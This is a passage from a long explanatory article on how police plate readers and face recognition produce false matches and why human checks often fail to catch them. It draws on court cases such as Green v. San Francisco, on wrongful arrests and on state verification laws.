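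American figures come from more varied sources. BGR's *How Often Are Toll Cameras Wrong?* cites a study for the Washington State Transportation Commission that found "greater than 95% accuracy" in real-world use as of 2024. A lawyer suing the police over a wrongful stop put the error rate at up to 8 per cent, according to ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*. Flock Safety, which sells plate readers to more than 5,000 US law enforcement agencies, claims accuracy in the "high 90s" but does not publish exact error rates, according to Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

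These figures may not account for errors in identifying the plate's state. Nayar cites a finding that readers got the state wrong on one plate in ten, in addition to any other errors. Gadget Review traces a figure of roughly 10 per cent to a 2021 test by IPVM, a publication that tests surveillance equipment. Nayar does not give the sample or the conditions, so the figure is better evidence that such errors are common than of their exact rate on the road.

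A misread is not yet a false hit, meaning a hit on a vehicle that police do not want. Suppose that a town's cameras read 100,000 plates a day and get 5 per cent of them wrong. That makes 5,000 misreads, and nearly all are harmless, because a misread produces a hit only if the wrong text happens to equal a listed plate. If the hotlist holds 20,000 plates and there are 100 million possible numbers, the expected number of false hits is

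100,000 × 0.05 × (20,000 / 100,000,000) = 1 a day

If two listed vehicles pass the cameras on a day with one false hit, police get three hits in total. Plate readers that read 95 per cent of plates correctly can therefore be wrong in a third of their hits. With two listed vehicles passing each day, they will also miss one about every ten days by misreading its plate.

The number of false hits is proportional to the misread rate and to the length of the list. Expanding the list to 200,000 plates would bring false hits to ten a day, but would add hardly any true hits if the extra plates came from the other end of the country.

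Confusing states can cause more false hits than misreading characters. Suppose that 2,000 of the listed plates come from other states that use the same format, and that the software compares only the characters. Even correct reads would then produce 100,000 × (2,000 / 100,000,000) = 2 false hits a day, twice as many as misreads cause. Software that also read the state correctly nine times in ten would remove most of these.

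The calculation assumes that misreads are spread evenly over all possible numbers, but plate readers make some mistakes repeatedly, such as reading a 3 as a 7. A driver whose number becomes a wanted one when misread this way could trigger a false match on every trip to work.

Police in Roseville, California, studied nearly 1,500 alerts from Flock cameras and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71 per cent of them. The headline of APH Networks' *Flock's AI Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates*, a repost of a CNET article, wrongly presents this as a share of all plates. The share of wrong hits can be far higher than the share of misread plates. The imaginary town's cameras would produce the same share of wrong hits as Roseville's if a listed vehicle passed only once every two and a half days. The share of wrong alerts is still what matters to an officer in Roseville,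 who would have stopped the wrong car more often than the right one by acting on every alert without checking the plate.

Officers in Los Angeles acted on many false hits. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that an audit found the city's police had improperly "investigated" 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars. The department let its contract with Flock expire, partly for this reason. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of hits in those two months.

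### Green v. San Francisco

In *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described a stop in which several officers could have caught a misread plate. San Francisco police knew that their plate readers made mistakes. They trained officers to read the plate on the car and then confirm with the system that police wanted that number before acting on a hit. No policy specified whether the officer with the camera or the officer making the stop should make these checks.

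At about 11.15 pm on 30 March 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy 1992 Lexus past a patrol car with a plate reader, which misread her number, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The photograph was too dark and blurry to read, and Officer Alberto Esparza could not see the plate. He and his partner had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the hit to other officers, describing a dark Lexus and reading out the misread number. A dispatcher looked up 5SOW750 and replied that it was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck.

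The dispatcher ran the second check correctly, but on the wrong number. The query confirmed that some vehicle was wanted, which made the hit seem more reliable than it was. To catch a misread, officers have to query the number they themselves have read from the car.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim had heard the radio traffic when Green drove past him. He saw that the first three characters of her plate matched and did not read the rest. He knew the number belonged to a GMC truck, and he asked Esparza to describe the car again. He then followed Green while he waited for other officers, and stopped directly behind her at a red light with a clear view of her plate. He later admitted that if he had read the full plate, he would have had no reasonable suspicion, the legal minimum for a stop.

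When the other officers arrived, Kim signalled Green to pull over, and she did so at once. At least four officers pointed guns at her, including, by her account, a shotgun. Kim handcuffed her on her knees, and officers searched her and her car. Kim ran her full number only after they had found nothing. ABA Journal reports that she then heard one officer ask, "It's not a seven?", and another answer, "No, three five zero." Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, though the city maintained that it was much shorter. Green, a 47-year-old driver for the city's transit system, had no criminal record. Her lawyer said she needed counselling and missed several weeks of work.

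Kim assumed that Esparza had checked the plate, although Esparza never said so. TheNewspaper.com's *California* (2014) adds that Esparza thought the officer making the stop would check it. The court's opinion records only Kim's assumption, but either way each officer left the check to the other. A department can prevent this by assigning each check to a named person.

In 2011 a district judge dismissed Green's lawsuit, calling Kim's belief a reasonable mistake made in good faith. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in May 2014. Officers may rely on what a colleague tells them, and the judges said Kim could have relied on Esparza's reading of the plate even if it was wrong. But Esparza had not reported checking the plate, and a jury could find it unreasonable for Kim to treat his silence as confirmation.

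When a vehicle doesn't match its plate number, either someone has moved the plate or the camera has misread it, and an officer can tell which only by reading the plate. The city argued that a Lexus with a truck's number suggested stolen plates, and so gave more reason for suspicion. That would be a good argument if Kim had read the plate. The court thought the mismatch arguably called for further investigation.

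The judges also held that a jury could find that the stop amounted to an arrest without sufficient grounds and that the officers used excessive force. Green had cooperated throughout, and police had no information that she was armed or had been involved in any violence.

EFF announced that the court had "put police on notice" that a hit without human verification does not justify a stop. The opinion states that an unconfirmed hit alone is not reasonable suspicion, but San Francisco had not disputed this, so the judges did not have to weigh opposing arguments on the point. They left a jury to decide whether the police had violated Green's rights. The city later paid her $495,000, according to Nayar.

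### Later wrongful stops

On 11 February 2026, officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, ordered a couple out of their car at gunpoint and handcuffed them. Their six-week-old baby was in the back, according to the Institute for Justice. The car's plate was APX 55X and the stolen one was APX 55Y. The motoring site Carscoops reports that after the handcuffing a dispatcher radioed that the plate had come back clear, and an officer replied, "Are you sure?" Since APX 55Y was stolen, the dispatcher had presumably looked up the number on the car, so this query exposed the mistake, unlike the one in Green's case. The officers would have caught the mistake if they had read the plate properly before the stop or waited for the answer to the query before drawing their guns.

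In Española, New Mexico, a plate reader mistook the 2 at the end of a plate for a 7. Police handcuffed the driver's 12-year-old sister, according to a lawsuit that CBS News describes. As in Sherwood, police had not checked the match by reading the plate themselves. A month later, police in the same city held a 17-year-old at gunpoint on his way home from school after mistaking his vehicle for one they associated with an armed robbery suspect.

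In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was driving her daughter, sister and nieces to a nail salon. They made the family lie face down on the pavement and handcuffed some of them, including children. Gilliam's plate had the same number as a stolen vehicle's, so checking the characters alone would have confirmed the match. But the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana, and Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. The officers compared neither the state nor the type of vehicle, and either check would have revealed the mistake. The city settled her lawsuit for $1.9 million in 2024.

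Sheriff's deputies in Contra Costa, California, stopped Brian Hofer and his brother on their way to their parents' house for Thanksgiving and held them at gunpoint. CBS News dates the stop to 2018 and Nayar dates it to 2019. The plate reader had recorded the plate correctly and the car matched, but police had already recovered the car after an earlier theft and left it on the hotlist. Reading the plate more carefully would not have revealed this error. The deputies needed to confirm that the entry was still current. Hofer, who now runs a privacy organisation and received a $49,500 settlement, told CBS News that people need to verify hits by hand but that this is not enough, because a plate can match an entry that is itself wrong.

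### Rules on checking a hit

British police do not need reasonable suspicion to stop a vehicle, because section 163 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop when a uniformed constable tells them to. In the UK, checking a match before a stop therefore helps to avoid mistakes but is not needed to make the stop lawful. Under the *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement*, an agency that subscribes to another agency's hotlist must monitor it, "assess a 'hit'" and respond as resources allow. The clause does not define what assessing a hit involves, though other parts of the standards provide some of what staff need to do it, such as a close-up image of the plate. The list must also contain enough information for police to respond appropriately to any entry they are expected to act on. Staff may correct a misread in the records, which matters because investigators search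 the same records later.

Some US states have made the check a condition of a lawful stop. Virginia did so in 2025 through *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* (Code of Virginia). Under this law, an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion. Before stopping the vehicle, an officer must either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate "or identifying characteristics" match the information in the database. The Virginia State Police (2025) repeat this rule in their policy.

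The word "or" weakens the requirement because, read literally, it lets an officer stop a silver Toyota without reading its plate if a silver Toyota is on the list. The officer also checks the car against the same database that produced the alert, so the check would not have exposed the outdated entry in Hofer's case. Virginia addresses outdated entries separately by requiring updates at least every 24 hours or as soon as practicable after they become available. These updates help only if somebody has removed the recovered car from the original list.

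The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), a law passed in March, is stricter. It requires an officer without independent suspicion to confirm by eye that the plate on the vehicle matches the image on the reader's screen, and to confirm "by other means" that the number is in one of the permitted databases. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8077* (2026), a bill, likewise provides that a match alone is not grounds for a stop.

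Washington's first step alone would not have helped Green. A legible image would have shown her own plate, 5SOW350, and matched her car. The mistake was in the text the software took from the image. Comparing the car with the image shows only that officers have found the vehicle the camera photographed. Under this law, the second step reveals a misread only if the officer looks up the number on the car instead of the number in the alert. A model policy from the state's attorney general, due by July 2027, could explicitly tell officers to use the number on the car.

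Neither law tells officers to consider who is driving, although both allow alerts based on outstanding warrants.

In Virginia, prosecutors cannot use evidence from a stop that broke the rule, but defendants can. This gives police a reason to comply, but it doesn't help someone like Green, because officers found no evidence in the car. Washington also lets injured people sue for damages. Both states require agencies to report yearly on stops that followed from alerts, but neither requires them to count mistaken stops.

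### When traffic gets in the way

Police object that officers cannot always complete a check in time. Techdirt's *Another Bogus Hit From A License Plate Reader* (2014) describes a stop near Kansas City in which officers tried to verify a plate but could not in heavy traffic. They apparently decided to stop the car rather than let a possible thief cross the state line, and they approached an innocent lawyer with guns drawn. The plate reader had misread one character. The president of the Fraternal Order of Police, a large US police organisation, told CBS News that plate readers are especially important during an immediate threat to life, such as an abduction.

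Police normally have to come up behind a car to stop it, and from there they can usually see its rear plate, even if traffic kept them from reading it at the moment of the alert. Officers have the most time before the most violent stops, because they wait for colleagues to arrive. Kim had time to stop behind Green at a red light. Following the car until someone has read the plate takes a few minutes and carries some risk that the driver notices and flees or that officers lose the car in traffic. If the car is merely stolen, that risk is small compared with the risk of pointing guns at a family, and the cost rule for acting on doubtful matches favours waiting.

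In an abduction, someone could die if police lose the car, so they may have to stop it before they are sure of the match. They can still read the plate once both cars are stationary, before ordering the driver out. If mud or darkness still hides the plate, they can keep their weapons pointed at the ground, as San Francisco trained its officers to do at lower levels of threat.

Confirming the entry is harder on the road than reading the plate, because it depends on a radio and on someone answering. Under a 2010 model policy from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which the Ninth Circuit quotes, officers must read the plate before the stop and must check its current status "when circumstances allow". As worded, the exception applies only to the status check, so a busy radio channel can excuse an officer for not knowing that a car has been recovered, but not for failing to read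 the plate.

### Penalties sent by post

When a camera enforces a bus lane, no officer sees the vehicle. In Wolverhampton, for example, fixed cameras record vehicles that seem to have broken the rules, and authorised staff review the footage of each one before issuing a penalty notice, according to the City of Wolverhampton Council. Their review replaces the officer's look at the car, and unlike the officer, they can take an extra minute without any harm.

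The clerk also has more wrong matches to catch, because bus-lane enforcement does not use a hotlist. The council sends the notice to the registered keeper of the number the software reads, so a misread can affect any vehicle owner. In the imaginary town, only one misread in 5,000 matched a plate that police wanted. If 30 million of the 100 million possible numbers belong to registered vehicles, three misreads in ten will match one of them. Out of 1,000 recorded offences with 5 per cent misread, about 15 notices would go to uninvolved people unless the clerk caught the errors.

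In 2021 David and Paula Knight, a couple in Surrey, received a notice for driving in a bus lane in Bath, where neither had been that day. The photograph showed a pedestrian in a T-shirt with the word KNITTER, and the Knights' van had the plate KN19 TER. According to ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021), they first thought the notice was a friend's practical joke. The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian's Shirt Is a License Plate* explains that the strap of the pedestrian's bag hid part of the lettering. Current British plates have digits in the third and fourth places, so software designed for that format may have been more likely to read the I as a 1 and the half-hidden T as a 9.

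The Independent's *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top* reports a match made from an image with no vehicle in it. A clerk could have rejected the match without reading a single character. Either nobody looked at the image before the council sent the notice, or somebody approved it without taking in what it showed. When the couple, the Knights, phoned, council staff laughed and cancelled the penalty, which had by then risen by half to £90.

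A keeper who wants to contest a notice first writes to the council that sent it. Bath and North East Somerset Council accepts challenges online or by post, and asks for the notice number, a code from the notice and the vehicle's registration. If the council rejects a formal challenge, the keeper can appeal to an independent adjudicator. Guidance from Swindon Borough Council says a notice can be cancelled if someone took the vehicle without the owner's consent. This covers a stolen car but generally not one borrowed by a relative or friend, and the council asks for a crime reference number if possible. A council can therefore usually hold the keeper responsible for a bus-lane penalty whoever was driving, whereas police who stop a car must still find out who is driving it.

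Under the appeal process, an innocent person has to find the mistake themselves, and the penalty can go up while they do it. The Knights could win with one phone call because the council had sent them the photograph. If the camera had misread the plate of another van of the same model and colour, they would have had to spot one wrong character in the picture or prove that their own van was somewhere else.

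## Why did human checks fail to prevent known wrongful arrests?

Police would not have stopped several drivers at gunpoint if an officer had read the plate. Wrongful arrests after a face match are harder to explain, because in most documented cases a detective, a bank investigator, a security guard or the victim of the crime looked at the pictures and agreed with the match.

Much of the detail about the American cases comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that represents several of the people arrested. Its lawyers present their clients' side, and courts have not yet tested some of their claims, but they quote police emails, warrants and case notes that would otherwise be hard to find.

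| Person arrested | Source of the match | Who judged the likeness | What pointed to innocence | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | Grainy still of a shoplifter | Security guard, at a photo line-up | He was driving home from work | About 30 hours |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, June 2021, on a Maryland warrant | Bank camera still; searcher unknown | Bank investigator, then a detective | Family and location records in Oklahoma | 177 days |
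| Robert Dillon, Florida, August 2024 | Photographs of a screen showing CCTV | Investigating officer; restaurant manager, at a line-up | A facial scar; a home over 300 miles away | Overnight |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, July 2025, on a North Dakota warrant | Photograph on a fake identity card | Detective | Bank records | 163 days |
| Alvi Choudhury, Southampton, January 2026 | CCTV of a burglary | Police officers | By his account, a visibly different face | Nearly 10 hours |
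| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina, on a Florida warrant; case dropped May 2026 | Car park CCTV | Two witnesses, at line-ups | Timesheets from work | 83 to 86 days |

Published accounts disagree about how long Lipps and Richardson spent in jail. For Lipps, Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* gives four months, and FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* gives six. US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, according to Tom's Hardware. She left jail in North Dakota on Christmas Eve, according to KVRR's *Moorhead attorney hired to determine if lawsuit will be filed*, so she was held for 163 days in total. The false match does not explain all of that time. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of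 her time in Tennessee involved unrelated probation violations, and FindLaw links the delay to her contesting extradition.

The figure of "more than 50 days" covers only Richardson's time in jail in Florida. He says in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his* that he first spent 33 days in a North Carolina jail and then "another 50 days" in Jacksonville. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* puts the second period at 53 days.

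### Officers who compared the pictures themselves

Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes when face recognition software matched the CCTV to Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer who lives 100 miles away in Southampton. Police had his photograph from a mistaken arrest in 2021. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no facial hair, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. The force defended the arrest, saying officers had made a visual assessment after the match.

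That defence relies on the officers' comparison of the faces, which is the step that failed. If Choudhury's description is fair, officers accepted the match despite obvious differences. If the two men do look alike, careful officers could have made the same mistake, so comparing faces was not enough to justify an arrest. Either way, officers needed some reason to think Choudhury had been in Milton Keynes.

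Police in Maryland had comparisons by two people to rely on when they sought Kimberlee Williams. In December 2019, a woman impersonated a customer at a bank in Montgomery County and withdrew cash. The bank's investigator circulated an alert, and someone who replied suggested Williams "using facial recognition software". The investigator told police that a comparison of her arrest photographs with the bank's stills had identified her. In a letter to the county's police chief, the ACLU (2026) points out that he did not say who ran the search, which picture they used or how many other candidates the software returned. NDTV reports that the investigator ran the search himself, but according to the memo the ACLU quotes, the suggestion came in a reply to his alert.

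One detective wrote to colleagues that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out. Instead, a different detective compared the bank's stills with Williams's arrest photographs, which only repeated the bank's comparison, and wrote in the application for charges that he had confirmed she was the suspect.

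He also noted that police in Oklahoma had arrested Williams in 2017 for writing bad cheques. This may have seemed to support the match, but a search of arrest photographs can only return people whom police have arrested, so anyone it wrongly matches will also have an arrest record. Police also had a lead that did not depend on face recognition. In a related fraud, the culprit had used a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, but the ACLU found no record that anybody looked into it.

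The application did not mention face recognition. It stated that "the bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect", so the magistrate could not know that the identification began with an anonymous search. Williams had never been to Maryland before officers flew her there. When Montgomery County dropped its case in October 2021, she was transferred to another county's jail because two neighbouring counties had charged her based on the same identification. She lost her job and was released around Christmas that year, six months after her arrest.

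In the Lipps case, one police department acted on a lead that another had rejected. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran a photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a commercial system that searches pictures from the internet. It returned a social media photograph of Lipps. The police passed the match to detectives in neighbouring Fargo, who were investigating similar bank thefts, but did not send it to prosecutors. A Fargo detective compared Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect and concluded from her facial features, build and hair that she was the thief.

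Fargo's police chief later said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with pictures from the bank's cameras. They therefore believed the software had matched Lipps to the woman at the counter, when it had only matched her to a photograph on a card the woman carried. Tom's Hardware also reports that the search used surveillance footage. Lipps's lawyers say her face and build differed from the thief's, and that she has a neck tattoo the thief didn't have. The case eventually ended because her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time. By then, according to her lawsuit, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

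People who know the suspect or saw the culprit can also wrongly confirm a match. After a false match in 2022, Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm that he was the man in the picture. The probation officer confirmed it, then withdrew the identification too late to prevent Sawyer's arrest. In New Jersey, an officer who had seen a shoplifter before the man fled looked at the match and said it fitted his memory. The man in the match, Nijeer Parks, had been miles away but still spent ten days in jail.

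### Why a line-up repeats the software's mistake

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among pictures of people whom police know to be innocent, called fillers. US police commonly use five fillers. The procedure works best when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his appearance, such as his phone being near the crime. If he is innocent, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so a witness picking him out is significant evidence of guilt.

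After a face search, police suspect someone because he looks like the culprit. FACES, the system that the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs for other agencies, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If the culprit is not in such a gallery, the software will still return the faces that look most like his. An officer puts one of those people in a line-up and chooses fillers who resemble that person, not the culprit. The witness then sees six innocent people, and the one who looks most like the culprit is usually the one the software selected for that resemblance. Lawyers for Robert Dillon argue in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the witness's choice does not corroborate the match but "merely repeats it".

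The odds calculation for a reviewer also works for a witness. If police found a suspect through phone records, and 60 per cent of witnesses would pick him if he were guilty but only 6 per cent if he were innocent, an identification raises the odds of guilt tenfold, from even to 10 to 1. If he looks so much like the culprit that 40 per cent would pick him even if he were innocent, the odds rise only 1.5-fold, from even to 3 to 2. If witnesses cannot tell the two men apart, an identification does not change the odds. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

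Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a false match and a line-up. In her case, a federal court in Michigan said in 2025 that putting a false match in a line-up is "likely to cause the false match to be selected", as quoted in the ACLU's letter to Montgomery County. Detroit's police chief had conceded in 2023 that showing a witness the person who looks most like the suspect can taint the procedure.

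A line-up was a poor check in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020. The only witness was a security guard who had not seen the theft, according to TechYes. The guard presumably knew the thief's face only from the video, so the line-up amounted to another comparison of photographs.

The case against Dillon had a better witness and much more evidence that the match was wrong. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the restaurant's CCTV footage as it played on a computer screen. The investigating officer circulated pictures of the man, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers. ACLU lawyers believe the sergeant searched with the photographs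 of the screen, in which the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

Dillon says the investigating officer phoned him that day and said he was convinced Dillon was the man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer could have checked the footage for the scar, but according to the complaint, he didn't, and he didn't record the call either.

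Two months after the incident, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Police wanted to know who the man was, and she had seen him several times before, so it matters less than Dillon's lawyers suggest that she had been busy and had not watched the man's dealings with the girl. She called the man a regular customer, which should have helped Dillon more than her choice of photograph hurt him, since few people are regulars at a restaurant 300 miles from home.

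Police also checked plate-reader records and found that no reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles over three days. This was the only check they ran that did not depend on his face, and it did not support the match, though the lack of a record does not prove he was absent. The officer left this result out of his warrant application, along with the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. He told the judge that the manager had chosen "the same subject" as the software, as if the two identifications were independent.

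Deputies arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October, 59 days later (the complaint says 69). He borrowed money and pledged his truck to get out of jail. He missed about a month of work during the most profitable part of the stone crab season, and it took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record.

Richardson's case shows that even good witnesses can confirm a false match. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park and later learned that it was stolen. A search with CCTV stills returned Richardson as an "85% match". The buyer and his brother each picked him from a line-up, on separate occasions. Both had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, the sheriff's office told Action News Jax. Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away.

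In a statement published in Action News Jax's *JSO*, the sheriff's office argued that face recognition was "certainly not the only tool". It cited the two witnesses, other evidence that it did not describe, and two judges who found sufficient grounds for the arrest. One judge did so after a contested hearing at which the buyer identified Richardson again. But the buyer had already chosen Richardson's photograph by then, and may have been recognising the photograph. Both judges relied on witnesses who had chosen from a line-up built around the software's candidate. Richardson also says the others in the line-up looked nothing like him, which would have made him even easier to pick.

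Richardson's timesheets did not have this weakness. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, his lawyer tried for months to present them, while Richardson lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

### When the face is the right one

Better face comparison would not have prevented the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old father, reported by Payne (2026) in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. A man on a dating app sent two photographs that appeared to show himself to an undercover Jacksonville officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The sheriff's office searched FACES and correctly identified the father as the person in the photographs. But the man on the app was a stranger who had taken the pictures from Facebook, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show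 how not to use facial recognition*.

Police arrested the stranger, an assistant manager at a supermarket, and a court then ordered him to live apart from his children, including a baby. The check needed to establish who controlled the account, which neither a better algorithm nor a more careful reviewer could determine from the photographs.

The Lipps case had the same gap. Fargo's police chief explained that the photograph on a fake identity card might not show the person using it. It is unclear whether the card showed Lipps or someone who looked like her. Either way, the detective needed to show that Lipps was the woman at the bank.

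### What identity documents can correct

Officers in London detained Shaun Thompson after a false live face recognition alert, even though he had identity documents. He went to court to challenge the Met's policy on using the technology, and lost. Because the case was about the policy, the ruling does not settle whether officers should have believed his documents sooner.

Identity documents can correct a mistaken live alert, but they reinforce the mistake when police arrest someone on a warrant that names the wrong person. The warrant for Dillon named him, so his driving licence would have confirmed that he was the man deputies had been sent to arrest. His wife told the deputy that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and the deputy replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." After a retrospective search, anyone correcting a mistaken match has to do so before the name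 reaches a warrant.

In the United States, immigration officers may reportedly let a match outweigh documents. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic congressman, told 404 Media that officials had described a match from their phone app, Mobile Fortify, as definitive, and had said that an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. This is a politician's account of what officials told him, not a published rule, and it does not show how often officers have acted that way. Officers can have good reasons to doubt a document, such as signs of forgery, but a contradictory match is a poor reason because the document is there to test the match.

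### "Only a lead"

Police usually reply that a face match is an investigative lead and that officers who treat it as more have misused it. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office gave this answer when Dillon sued. It said that results are "never 'matches'" and that any officer who found probable cause (the US legal standard for an arrest) based on a result alone was solely liable. It called the failure "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The amended complaint no longer names the sheriff as a defendant.

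This fairly describes what the investigating officer did wrong, since he, not the software, left the plate-reader results out of the warrant. Pinellas also had an agreement that Jacksonville Beach officers would take its training before using the system. But the officer who investigated Dillon did not run the search. He received the result by email, as a name and a percentage, so training only the software's operators would not have reached him.

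A similarity score given as a percentage is easily mistaken for the chance that the match is right. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, defending its work on Richardson's case, described the score as "a probability rating" of how similar the patterns are. Prosecutors said the 85 per cent match and the two witnesses together established probable cause. This treats the match and the line-up as separate evidence, although the line-up followed from the match. The sheriff had said a year earlier that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause.

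Other agencies also place responsibility on someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said that prosecutors alone decide on a warrant. In its answer to Lipps's lawsuit, Fargo emphasised that other agencies ran the searches, denied breaking the law and said that its investigators had used other methods too. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, Fargo also admitted that it had no written policy on face recognition and no training of its own. When so many people are involved, each can assume that the real check is somebody else's job, as Sergeant Kim did before he stopped Denise Green.

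Warnings to verify a match may not protect people if officers keep misunderstanding them. Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, argued in 2024 that such warnings do not work. He cited the case of Randal Quran Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia for a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The Louisiana agency's contract with Clearview AI required further research to verify any identity, but its officers obtained a warrant on the match alone.

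The known wrongful arrests prove somewhat less than Wessler claims, because when a warning prevents an arrest, no lawsuit follows. This may have happened in West Fargo, where policy barred officers from relying on face recognition alone and they did not seek charges against Lipps. Her lawyers say that was because nothing corroborated the match. Nobody knows how many other officers have declined to pursue an uncorroborated match.

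Still, most of the officers in these cases did not simply ignore the rule. Jacksonville Beach's written order required any action to rest on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the software's results. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably take a line-up to be such a determination, and that seems right, because the order did not say what kind of evidence would be independent of the match.

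A rule against relying on a match alone therefore offers little protection from an officer who adds only a second look at the same face. Detroit has since barred arrests based only on a match and a line-up, under its settlement with Robert Williams. Jacksonville officers built a line-up around Richardson in 2025, after three such arrests in Detroit had become public and Detroit's police chief had explained the problem. By then, an agency that left the rule vague could no longer plausibly blame a wrongful arrest on one officer's lapse.

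### What the number of known cases leaves out

In April 2026, the ACLU of Maryland described Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false face match. By July, the ACLU counted 15. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police use of technology, put the number at at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*.

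These numbers do not give an error rate, because there is no national total of searches or of the arrests that followed them. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate after 10,000 searches than after ten million. Even with a total of searches, measuring how well people check matches would require knowing how many false candidates reviewers saw and how many they accepted. The ACLU reports that more than half of its 15 cases involved line-ups. This shows that line-ups often fail to catch a false match, but not that they fail more often than a detective's own comparison.

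It is also hard to say which cases to count. In 2021, police in Minnesota detained 19-year-old Kylese Perryman for five days over a carjacking and robberies, though his work timesheets and phone data supported his claim that he was elsewhere. His lawyers blamed face recognition. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that, according to Hennepin County, its analysts had tried the software but found the images too unclear to proceed. A detective had compared photographs by eye. If the county is right, a person made this mistake without software, and a count of face recognition errors would not include it. The case of the father in Jacksonville is hard to classify for the opposite reason, because police relied on a match that was correct.

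Some cases take years to emerge. Kimberlee Williams's arrest became public almost five years after it happened, too late for her to sue for malicious prosecution. The warrant application had concealed the search, and defendants cannot challenge a search they never learn about. Wessler says some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of these search tools.

In the known cases, it was probably also unusually easy to show that police were wrong. Richardson had timesheets and Lipps had bank records, and both were hundreds of miles from the crime. Someone who lives near a robbed shop, works for cash and was home alone that evening would have little evidence to counter a match and a witness. After several months in jail, he might plead guilty in return for release, and the crime would then be recorded as solved.

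Willie Allen Lynch's dispute over a face recognition match has stayed unresolved. Detectives in Jacksonville arrested him in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine, after an analyst ran a poor-quality photograph through FACES. The software rated the match as low-confidence, but the analyst sent officers Lynch's picture and criminal history and named him as the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false. The ACLU says he could not get enough information about the search before trial to contest the match.

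## How well can people tell a false face match from a true one?

In most of the known wrongful arrests, somebody compared two faces and wrongly agreed with the match. Psychologists have measured how often people make this mistake by showing them pairs of photographs and asking whether each pair shows one person or two. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the average person gets 10 to 30 per cent of these judgements wrong when the faces are unfamiliar, depending on the test. Police reviewers see harder pairs than these tests usually contain, because software has selected the faces for their similarity.

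### Why strangers are hard to match

People can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, from an odd angle or after a haircut. They have seen the friend's face in many conditions, so they know which differences to ignore. With a stranger, they have only the two pictures they are comparing. If the nose looks wider in one, the pictures may show two people, or the camera may have been closer.

Good photographs reduce matching errors but do not eliminate them. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, report error rates of up to 20 per cent even when the pictures are sharp and the lighting, pose and expression are similar. They also report that people get worse at noticing that two faces belong to different people during a long session or under time pressure. An officer watching a live system may work under both conditions.

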